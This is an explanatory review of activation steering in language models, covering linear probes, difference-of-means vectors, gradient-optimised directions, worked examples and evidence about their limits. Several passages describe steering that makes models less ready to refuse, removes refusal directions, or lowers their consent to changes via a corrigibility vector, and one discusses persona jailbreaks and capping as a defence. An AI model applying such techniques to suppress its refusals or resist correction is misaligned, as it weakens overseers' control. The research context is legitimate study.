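# Steering language models with gradient-based and adversarial changes to their activations

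## Activations, linear probes and steering vectors

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The weights learned in training stay the same, so the change disappears when the editing stops. Researchers use steering to make models more truthful, less toxic or less ready to refuse, and to test ideas about how a model works inside. The simplest methods add one fixed vector to the activations, taken from a linear classifier or from the difference between two average activations. Others choose the edit by gradient descent or adversarial search, sometimes to increase one behaviour while reducing another. The linear methods are the baseline for testing whether these more complex methods give better control or fewer side effects.

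### The residual stream and additive steering

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a small neural network that works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, the model converts this total into probabilities for the next token.

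An activation, written h, is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. In the residual stream, this vector has hundreds of entries in a small model, 1,600 in GPT-2-XL, and sometimes tens of thousands in large models.

Since the layers themselves work by addition, an outside intervention can do the same. Additive steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the strength coefficient. A negative α pushes the other way. Information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so an edit halfway up the stack can influence everything computed above it. The user has to choose the layer, the token positions and α. What the formula lacks is any dependence on h. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, a 2024 paper on steering refusals, treats this as a major limitation: the push is the same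 however much of the behaviour the model was already going to show, so one value of α can lead to different results in different contexts.

### Two ways to find a direction

Both standard methods start from labelled examples. To study truthfulness, for example, a researcher collects true and false answers, runs each one through the model, and records the label and the activation vector at a chosen layer, usually at the last token.

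A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on those vectors, usually by logistic regression. The probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where w is a weight vector, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make p high on the positive examples and low on the negative ones. It does this by minimising the average of −log p over the positives and −log(1 − p) over the negatives, often with a penalty on large weights. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on held-out examples. To steer the model, they reuse w as the steering vector v, because moving h along w raises p more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

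The difference of means needs no training at all:

v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it)

This vector points from the centre of one cloud of activations to the centre of the other. It usually differs from w, which also depends on how the activations spread around those centres.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the label. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite the example of a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black stones from white reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. Low accuracy may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong property to probe for.

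### The early linear methods

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to steer a model. They trained one probe for each attention head in LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Many probes were no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. The method selects the heads with the most accurate probes and, at each new token, shifts their outputs by α standard deviations along the truthful direction.

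Their comparison of directions used a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model cannot score well by declining to comment on everything. The unedited model scored 30.5%. With each direction at its own best strength, a random vector scored 31.2%, the probe's weight vector 34.8% and the difference of means 42.3%. The probe's weight vector produced just over a third of the improvement that the difference of means did. A new technique that beats a linear probe may therefore still do worse than the best simple vector.

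Activation addition removed the need for both a probe and a dataset. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the single word "Love", ran it again on "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed a new prompt. The model then completed "I hate you because" with a compliment. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Turner and colleagues contrast their method, which requires no optimisation, with earlier methods that do. The Plug and Play Language Model of 2020 used a separate classifier to perturb activations, and a 2022 method ran gradient descent for every new steering vector.

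A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so contrastive activation addition averages over hundreds of pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky and colleagues) made each pair from two copies of a two-option question, one ending with the answer letter that shows a behaviour and the other ending with the other letter. They subtracted the activations at the second letter from those at the first and averaged the differences across pairs. Because the question is identical within each pair, most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. They then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, consenting to changes in how the model works) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57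 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector, however, lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect one fixed vector to work across many unrelated prompts is the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known form, it holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If truthfulness is represented this way, moving the activations along its direction should make the output more truthful.

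The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list studies in which models represent the days of the week as a circle and numbers as a spiral. The weak form, that some features are directions, is safe to assume but doesn't establish that the particular feature a researcher wants to steer is one of them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, developed a version more relevant to steering. It links three claims about a concept: that word pairs differing only in that concept (such as king and queen) share a common subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They proved that a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors unifies the three.

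The proof covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, but most steering happens in the middle of the network, so the proof does not justify steering with probes in general. Storing a feature as a direction also does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* therefore separates linear representation from linear accessibility, and finds a quantitative gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can achieve. The hypothesis is better taken as a motivation for linear steering than as a justification of it.

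*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes a further assumption, that concepts that do not logically interfere lie at right angles to each other. Pushing along one would then leave the others unchanged, and steering would be lossless in the ideal case. Measured side effects show how far real models fall short of that ideal.

### Removing a component, and capping

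Besides adding a vector to an activation h, one can remove or cap the activation's component along a direction v. Let v have length 1. The dot product h·v, called the projection of h on v, measures how far h extends in that direction. Removal by projection subtracts that amount along v, so that nothing is left in that direction. Capping changes h only when the projection passes a threshold τ, and moves the projection back to τ. The table gives the formulas and shows what happens to two activations, with projections of 3 and 7.

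| Edit | Formula for h′ | Projection of 3 becomes | Projection of 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, α = 2 | h + αv | 5 | 9 |
| Removing by projection | h − (h·v)v | 0 | 0 |
| Capping, with a minimum of τ = 5 | h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0) | 5 | 7 |

In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), projecting out a direction for answer correctness reduced a classifier's performance to chance in all five models tested, which shows that the classifier needed that direction. This doesn't imply that steering along the direction would change a model's output, nor does an effect from steering imply that a classifier needs the direction.

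The capping formula comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Its direction runs from a model's average activation while playing other characters to its average activation as the ordinary assistant, and its threshold is the 25th percentile of projections over a large collection of responses. The paper tested capping against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that assign the model a harmful persona. Capping a band of middle-to-late layers in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss on four capability benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by trying a range of settings on those same tests, which probably inflates the figure slightly. Still, capping is appealing when side effects are a concern because it leaves typical activations unchanged.

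### Success, off-target effects and strength

Steering succeeds when the target behaviour changes in the intended direction. On multiple-choice questions, the measure is usually the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour; on free text, it is a score from a classifier or another language model acting as judge. Averages of these measures can mislead, because a vector with a good average effect often does nothing on some inputs and has the opposite of the intended effect on others (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

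An off-target effect is any unintended change caused by steering, such as lost accuracy, clumsier prose or weaker safety behaviour. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, use "specificity" to mean a targeted change with little spillover into unrelated behaviour. Some studies check for spillover with a general-knowledge test such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues report no significant effect on MMLU, though the average probability of a correct answer ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with steering, compared with 0.63 without it. Other studies compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text with and without steering, which is zero if the predictions are identical.

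Increasing the steering strength increases both the intended effect and the off-target effects. Later layers rescale an activation before they use it, so if the added vector v is ten times as long as the original activation h, little of what the model had computed from the prompt remains. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the combined truthfulness score rose with strength and then fell. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, found that stronger steering also made a model's responses more alike, which tests of coherence alone would miss. At extreme strengths, the text becomes incoherent. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), some vectors for mathematical concepts, at high strength, produced output in which 94% of the words were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore".

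Comparing two methods at a single strength each therefore shows little about which is better. In the truthfulness experiment, the difference of means beat the probe weights, but its KL divergence was 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe weights, so part of its lead may come from a stronger intervention. Raw values of α are also not comparable across models, because larger models have longer activations. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) avoids this problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

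### Prompts and random vectors as comparisons

The easiest way to get a behaviour from a language model is to prompt for it. Steering that does no better than a prompt may still help researchers understand the model's internals, but it has little practical use as a control method. Early papers report mixed results. When Li and colleagues gave both methods the same small share of the questions, steering scored 43.5%, a prompt containing example answers scored 49.5%, and the two combined scored 51.4%. In the Llama 2 13B results of Panickssery and colleagues, the steering vector alone did better than an instruction alone on four of seven behaviours and worse on the other three. Deshpande and colleagues used steered text to train safety classifiers, and only 41 of their 136 steering configurations produced better classifiers than prompted text did.

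A random-vector control tests whether the particular direction of a steering vector matters, which a comparison with prompting cannot do. Any sufficiently large disturbance to the activations changes a model's output, and some of those changes will look like success. For example, a model may stop refusing requests only because its output has become incoherent. The control repeats the experiment with a random vector of the same length, or with a vector built from the same examples after shuffling their labels. The shuffled version is stricter because it keeps the data and procedure the same and removes only the link to the behaviour.

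*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds an even stricter control, using random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. Across 109 combinations of settings, contrastive activation addition shifted behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), while the effects of all three kinds of control stayed near zero. The shift therefore came from the vector's direction, not the size of the perturbation. The model may also represent the behaviour in other ways, and a gradient might find a better direction.

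## How a gradient chooses a steering direction

A gradient turns the search for a steering direction into a calculation. Take any score F that depends on the activation h, such as a probe's output or the log-probability of a particular reply. The gradient ∇F(h) lists how fast F changes along each coordinate of h. For a small change δ,

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + ∇F(h)·δ

and among all small changes of the same length, the one parallel to ∇F(h) raises F the most. The answer depends on which score the researcher differentiates and on how they measure the length of a step, and it holds only near h.

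### Probe gradients and output gradients

A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b. The gradient of this score with respect to h is always w, so adding the weight vector is a form of gradient steering that uses the same direction for every prompt. The gradient of a nonlinear probe varies with h. For example, a quadratic probe has the score hᵀWh + w·h + b, where W is a symmetric matrix, and its gradient is 2Wh + w. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) uses this gradient as the steering direction.

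For an output gradient, F is instead log P(y | h), the log-probability the model assigns to some chosen text y when the activation at the edited layer is h. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, computes the gradient of F with respect to h by working back through all the later layers. Those layers are nonlinear, so the gradient usually varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers who want a single vector add up the loss over many prompts and adjust the vector by gradient descent to minimize the total.

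The output gradient has a simple form at the end of the network, where the model gives each token y a probability proportional to exp(h·γ_y). Here h is the final activation and γ_y is a fixed output vector for that token. The gradient of log P(y | h) with respect to h is γ_y minus the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The log-ratio between the probabilities of two tokens y and z has the constant gradient γ_y − γ_z. This difference doesn't take any other token's output vector into account, so moving h along it can shift probability to words unrelated to either token.

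A probe's gradient is computed without the later layers, so it gives the direction that changes the probe's output fastest, whether or not the later layers use that direction. *RAPTOR* (2026) shows that the probe's output is easy to change. It set the steering strength at each layer to bring the probe's probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001, and succeeded almost perfectly on every dataset. Some cases needed strengths of up to 249, compared with medians between 3.6 and 12.4. The paper used a separate judge for the generated text because a good probe score does not guarantee good writing.

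*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that features with a larger effect on a probe can have a smaller effect on the model's behaviour. It split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Removing the 16 features best aligned with a truth probe shifted the probe's margin by 0.16, compared with 0.05 for a different set of 16. But removing the aligned features reproduced only about a third of the behavioural change caused by removing the whole probe direction, while removing the other set reproduced two-thirds.

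An output gradient avoids this problem because it directly measures the effect on the output, but it does so for only one piece of text. If y is "Yes, I agree", the gradient may point towards agreement, or merely towards starting replies with "Yes". The calculation also does nothing to preserve fluency or the model's other behaviour unless the researcher adds a term for that.

### Worked example 1: reading a property and changing it

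The best direction for detecting a property can differ from the direction in which the property changes, even when everything is linear. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the averages of two classes differ by d = (1, 0). Within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, so the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

If both classes follow normal distributions with this covariance, the optimal linear classifier is the Fisher discriminant, whose weights are Σ⁻¹d. Here they are proportional to (1, −0.8).

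The second coordinate gets a weight of −0.8, even though its average is the same in both classes, because it shares noise with the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of that noise, which lowers the variance of the score from 1 to 0.36 while the gap between the class averages stays at 1. With classes of equal size, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

Rescaled to unit length, the classifier's weights are (0.78, −0.62), so steering one unit along them moves the second coordinate by −0.62 although the classes do not differ there. A unit step along the difference of means moves only the first coordinate, by 1. The step along the weights raises the classifier's score more, by 1.28 against 1.00. Which step changes the model's behaviour more depends on what the later layers compute from the two coordinates, and this cannot be determined from statistics of the activations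 at this layer.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described the same problem in brain recordings, where a classifier can put a large weight on a sensor that picks up only noise. They distinguish the filter, which is the weights that extract a signal, from the pattern, which is where the signal shows up in the data. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which again points along the difference of means.

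*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) pointed out that logistic regression can find a direction tilted away from a language model's truth direction. This happens when another feature varies in the dataset and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Probes built from the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements were about as accurate as logistic regression and had more causal influence on the model's output.

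The size of the tilt varies a great deal in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic-regression weights with the difference of means by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.98 to 0.99 for compassion in two models and 0.94 for honesty in Llama, but 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. The tilt also depends on the penalty on the weights, because a heavy penalty pulls a logistic probe towards the difference of means.

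Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the whole range between the two extremes. They computed directions of the form

(Σ + ρI)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix. A small ρ gives a direction close to the best classifier, and a very large ρ gives the difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, ρ = 1 gives a compromise proportional to (1, −0.4). They compared the directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, always at the same KL divergence on neutral text.

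Detection worked best with ρ near the average variance within a class. At that setting, a random positive example outscored a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best with ρ 10 to 316 times as large, which gives a direction close to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the direction at the average variance had 22–54% of the effect when probing and steering used the same texts. In an earlier comparison that used different texts for the two, the best probe seemed to steer about as well as the difference of means, but much of its apparent effect came from that mismatch.

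Sadeghi and Becker also checked whether a simple geometric rule explains these results. If behaviour responds only to the part of the push along d, a direction's effect should equal its cosine with d multiplied by how much harder it can push for the same side effect. This rule correctly predicted where steering peaked in all six cases. In LLaMA, it predicted that one truthfulness direction would have 0.74 of the difference-of-means effect, which matched the measurement. In Gemma, it predicted 0.53, but the measured value was 1.07. Gemma's difference of means contains a large component that neither detects truthfulness nor changes it, so every cosine with d is too low. The difference of means is a better default than the probe's weights, but it also picks up irrelevant differences between the two sets of examples.

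### Worked example 2: raising one score and lowering another

Steering often aims to replace one behaviour with another. Let a be the gradient of the target score, b the gradient of the score for the current behaviour, and c the gradient of some behaviour the user wants to protect. Take

a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.6), c = (0, 1)

A unit step along a raises the target score by 1, but it also raises the current behaviour's score by 0.8, because a and b point in similar directions. The margin between the two scores therefore grows by only 0.2. The protected score does not change.

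Maximising the margin itself means stepping along a − b = (0.2, −0.6). A unit step in that direction raises the margin by 0.63, more than three times as much, and moves the protected score by −0.95. The protected score changes this much because, in this example, the target and current behaviour differ most in the coordinate the user wanted left alone.

A dual objective can include a penalty for such damage. Choose v to maximise

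(a − b)·v − (μ/2)|v|² − (λ/2)(c·v)²

where μ sets the cost of a long step and λ the cost of moving the protected score in either direction. At the maximum the derivative with respect to v is zero:

(a − b) − μv − λc(c·v) = 0

Collecting the terms in v gives

v = (μI + λccᵀ)⁻¹(a − b)

Since c has length 1, the inverse removes a fraction λ/(μ + λ) of the part of a − b that lies along c and divides the result by μ. With μ = 1 and λ = 2, it removes two-thirds of that part, which leaves (0.2, −0.2). The table gives the change in each score after rescaling every solution to unit length.

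| λ (with μ = 1) | Unit step | Target | Current | Margin | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.32, −0.95) | +0.32 | −0.32 | 0.63 | −0.95 |
| 2 | (0.71, −0.71) | +0.71 | +0.14 | 0.57 | −0.71 |
| 8 | (0.95, −0.32) | +0.95 | +0.57 | 0.38 | −0.32 |
| → ∞ | (1, 0) | +1.00 | +0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Raising λ from 0 to 2 removes a quarter of the damage and reduces the margin by about a tenth. Full protection reduces the margin by more than two-thirds. The margin alone doesn't show whether the target behaviour became stronger or the current behaviour became weaker. Without a penalty, half of the margin comes from suppressing the current behaviour. At λ = 2, the current behaviour becomes slightly stronger, but the target behaviour strengthens more. A user who needs the current behaviour to weaken has to specify that separately.

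Researchers train vectors on losses of this general form. For example, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) optimise a refusal vector with a loss term that penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

### Counting every change in the output as a cost

A penalty on c protects only the behaviours explicitly listed. One alternative is to penalise any change in the model's predictions. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for the last layer in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They first object to adding probe weights to activations at all. A probe's weight vector is a rule for measuring activations, while a steering vector is a displacement. If one coordinate is measured in units ten times smaller, every displacement along it becomes ten times larger as a number, while the matching probe weight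 becomes ten times smaller. Adding probe weights to activations therefore makes sense only if ordinary distance between activations is the right measure of change.

Their replacement measures a step by the KL divergence between the predictions before and after it. For a small step δ this is approximately ½δᵀGδ, where G is the covariance of the tokens' output vectors under the current predictions. The cheapest way to raise the probe's score is then to solve

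Gδ = εw

for a small ε, take the step, recompute G and repeat. Often G has no usable inverse. If the model gives probability only to "father" and "uncle", G contains no variation in the direction from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues therefore use G + αI, which gives the solution the same form as the penalised one above, with the whole output distribution in place of the single behaviour c.

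The resulting path provably changes the predictions as little as possible for a given probe score. It also does the least damage to everything other than the concept, provided the output splits cleanly into the concept and the rest. After "He is my", for example, the model could then shift probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". In experiments on Gemma-3-4B, adding the probe vector directly also reached the target concept, but it moved probability to unrelated tokens along the way. When the model was meant to change "maintain" to "maintains", for instance, some of the probability went to "to". With the ordinary difference of means as the direction, plain addition often kept the KL divergence of the off-target distribution low as well, though it sometimes changed the ranking of the other words.

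Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove optimality in another sense. They build on LEACE, an earlier method for erasing a concept. Among all edits of the form Ah + b that leave no linear correlation between the activation and the concept, LEACE uses the one that moves activations the least, in average squared distance. For a concept with two classes, it computes the amount to remove with the classifier Σ⁻¹d and removes it along the difference of means d. In worked example 1, with activations measured from their overall average, LEACE subtracts h₁ − 0.8h₂ from the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Gaintseva and colleagues show that LEACE reduces to ordinary removal by projection when all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

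Both proofs are sound, but they recommend different edits because they count different things as damage. A theorem can prove that an edit is the smallest one that meets a stated condition, but not that the condition captures the behaviour or that the measure of damage matches what users would mind. Park and colleagues assume that their probe gives the right probability at every activation with a given score, including activations far from its training data, and they call this assumption stringent. Their proof, like the 2023 proof by Park, Choe and Veitch, covers only the last layer.

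### Why the formulas fail for large steps

Everything above except the erasure result treats the relevant scores as linear, or as nearly linear over a short step. A linear probe's score is exactly linear at any distance, so it keeps rising however unusual the activation becomes, but the model's behaviour does not track that score.

One reason is that probabilities saturate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model steering as an addition to the log-odds of a behaviour, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the log-odds start at −4, which means p = 0.018. If steering adds 4, a linear estimate from the gradient at the starting point gives a probability of about 0.09, but the true value is 0.5. Behaviour can therefore change little as steering strength increases, then change suddenly with a small further increase.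 Their model also adds the effect of examples in the prompt to that of the vector. On held-out settings, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities across five persona-related behaviours.

The gradient can also change direction as the activation moves. For the score F = h₁h₂, the gradient at h = (1, 0) is (0, 1). One unit in that direction leads to h = (1, 1), where the gradient is (1, 1), a rotation of 45 degrees. A fixed steering vector would still point along (0, 1), which is no longer the direction of steepest increase.

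Large steps weaken control over side effects most, because a protective constraint controls only the linear part of the change. For example, a step of length s might raise a margin by 0.2s and, through curvature alone, lower a protected score by 0.05s². At s = 0.1, the margin rises by 0.02 and the protected score falls by 0.0005. At s = 10, the margin rises by 2 but the protected score falls by 5, even though the direction is exactly perpendicular to the protected gradient. Park and colleagues correct for this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time, which requires more computation.

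### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Even without curvature, a perpendicular edit can affect something it was meant to leave alone. If r and v are orthogonal, removing v from an activation leaves its projection on r unchanged at the layer of the edit. But a later linear layer that adds half of the first coordinate to the second will carry any change in the first into the second.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether two orthogonal directions for refusal were independent. One was the difference of means, and the other was optimised to be orthogonal to it. They removed each direction in turn while Gemma 2 2B processed 128 prompts, and measured how closely the activations at every layer aligned with the other. In later layers, removing either direction reduced alignment with the other, so the two were not independent despite being orthogonal.

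They propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing either one from the activations leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. By adding a penalty for violations to the training loss, they found directions that barely affected each other and still controlled refusal. They could find several in succession, though each new one tended to be weaker. Removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, which suggests that the directions act on partly separate mechanisms. The criterion covers only edits that remove a direction, measured at the last token on a given set of prompts, so it does not guarantee independence when someone adds a vector instead or uses very different prompts.

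### Sensitive sectors

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* attributes a vector's uneven results across prompts to overlap between concept directions. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

For a given prompt, the axis is the line from its current representation to one that expresses the target concept in fluent text. Many concepts contribute to the difference between the two representations, and their components perpendicular to the axis cancel out. A steering vector estimated from other prompts never matches the axis exactly. The paper projects the vector's perpendicular error onto a plane spanned by the perpendicular component of the target concept and the main perpendicular direction of all the other concepts. The error helps in sectors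 of the plane where the target concept dominates it, while in the remaining sectors other concepts dominate and delay or suppress the target. The axis, plane and sectors together form the cylinder in the paper's title.

The paper proves that the axis and the steering vector predict the size of the sideways error but not the sector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis. Its experiments with Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, on 100 concepts, are consistent with this. When the sideways component was made smaller, the text stayed coherent for longer and the concept needed stronger steering to appear. Pairs of prompts with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths (a correlation of −0.034). This null result is weaker support, since a noisy estimate of when a concept first appears would also produce it.

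Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and explains unreliable steering differently. Steering was more reliable where the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and where the two classes were well separated along the steering vector. Braun infers that steering is unreliable for behaviours that no straight direction approximates well. Under the cylindrical account, every concept has a straight direction, and steering is unreliable because concepts overlap. Neither set of experiments rules out the other explanation.

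The impossibility proof covers only predictions made from two vectors, the axis and the steering vector. An output gradient is computed from the model itself at a particular prompt, so it contains local information about which sideways moves help. The researchers used this information to map the sectors for a prompt, optimising vectors to raise the probability of a target sentence and lower that of the original reply. The proof therefore limits what anyone can predict about a fixed vector, but leaves open how well an edit chosen separately for each prompt could work.

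## Tests of whether a readable direction can change behaviour

A probe can read a property along a direction that the model does not use. To test whether a direction matters, researchers change the activations along it and see how the output changes. The test is most informative when they know what the output should become, which is rare with ordinary text. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) therefore starts with a toy problem whose correct output can be computed exactly, then moves to a language model.

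### Belief states and birth years

The toy problem is a three-state hidden Markov model, a process that emits symbols according to a state the observer cannot see. An ideal observer tracks the belief, meaning the probability of each state given the symbols so far, which determines the correct prediction for the next symbol. Emneby and colleagues took a small transformer that an earlier team had trained on such sequences, computed the exact belief for every sequence of one to eight symbols, and fitted probes to read it from the activations. From each probe, they calculated the smallest edit to the activations that should move the belief to a chosen target. They compared the edited network's prediction with the ideal observer's.

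The language model was Llama-2-7B, reading prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people. Its output is an expected decade, the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the model's probabilities. Here the edit is a swap between two people, a base and a source. It gives the base activation the source's component along a direction v of length 1:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

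If v carries birth year, someone born in the 1920s should move towards the 1980s when the source was born then.

The researchers compared three ways of finding v. Ordinary least squares fits a probe by minimising its squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of the weights. They fitted ridge probes for a range of λ and kept the one whose edits worked best.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction v from the model's output instead of fitting a probe. It starts with a random v, makes the swap, runs the later layers, and measures how far the output is from what it should be if the model had the source's value. It then uses backpropagation and gradient descent to adjust v, repeating this over many pairs. DAS and optimised steering vectors both use output gradients, but DAS learns a direction for swapping, while a steering vector is learned for adding.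 In the toy problem, DAS learned two directions, because only two of three probabilities that sum to one can vary independently.

| Task | Method | Error when reading | Error after editing | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 90° |
| Belief | Ridge, best λ | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
| Belief | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Birth year | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
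| Birth year | Ridge, best λ | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Birth year | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe gave the most accurate readings on both tasks, but editing activations along its direction had almost no effect. In the birth-year task, the error after editing was the same as with no edit. Earlier work had found a direction that controls birth year in this model, so the failure was due to the probe. Even the more effective directions only halved the error.

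### Why an accurate probe can have no effect

Probe weights can include coordinates that merely share noise with the property, as the example of the Fisher discriminant showed. Emneby and colleagues identify another problem, with directions along which the activations hardly vary. They split the activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated with each other. The probe's weight on each component is then

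w = c/(σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target, σ² its variance and n the number of examples. Suppose a component has nothing to do with birth year. In a finite sample c still won't be exactly zero. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, c will typically be about σ/√n, which gives a weight of about 1/(σ√n) without a penalty.

With 8,000 examples, the weight is 0.011 for a component with σ = 1 and 1.1 for one with σ = 0.01, so the component that varies less gets a hundred times the weight. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best for birth years, the weights fall to about 0.005 and 0.00009.

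More data doesn't always fix this problem. The toy dataset contained every possible sequence, so it had no sampling noise, yet 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight was on a single component with almost no variance. Least squares magnifies any small covariance in such a component, whether or not it comes from sampling noise. Testing on held-out data doesn't always expose the problem either. It did for birth years, where the least-squares error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but in the toy problem the least-squares probe read unseen sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe and still had no effect on the output.

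Too large a penalty also made the edits worse, but the best setting for editing still smoothed more than was needed for reading, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment.

The theory covers regression on continuous targets, while most probes used for steering are logistic and many already include a penalty. Emneby and colleagues also chose λ by its effect on the output, so their ridge probe is not purely a reading method. They chose it on the same data they used to report results, so the probe's score is probably a little too high.

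### A readable failure that steering did not correct

In the birth-year task, the model had a usable direction that the least-squares probe missed. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) describes a harder case, in which no fixed direction seemed to help. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of 10,178 medical exam questions ten times, reasoning step by step. When at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". Liu uses the label to describe a pattern in the samples and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model.

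A linear probe on the last token of the answer distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy. This signal is weak, since always guessing "other" would score 66.7% and the probe identified only 34% of the overthinking cases. Liu's abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, but the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 62.3%. Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, with accuracy of up to 81.5%.

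Liu then tried 29 fixed linear configurations, mostly on all 1,273 test questions. They included differences of means, probe weights, edits at several layers at once, vectors taken from the end of the prompt, and combinations of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy. The main vectors, one for each type of failure, changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4), and a vector for what all the failures share lowered it by 12.1 points. In the three conditions Liu examined in detail, between 38% and 56% of answers changed, so the edits were not simply too weak. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

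Liu estimates that each test had about a 20% chance of detecting a small gain. The 29 results share a model and a set of questions, so they are weaker evidence than 29 independent tests would be. To check that the code worked, Liu used it to steer refusals on 50 borderline prompts. Steering towards refusal raised the number of refusals from 4 to at most 9, and steering towards compliance had no clear effect. This rules out broken code, but a refusal can be determined by the model's first token, whereas a medical answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

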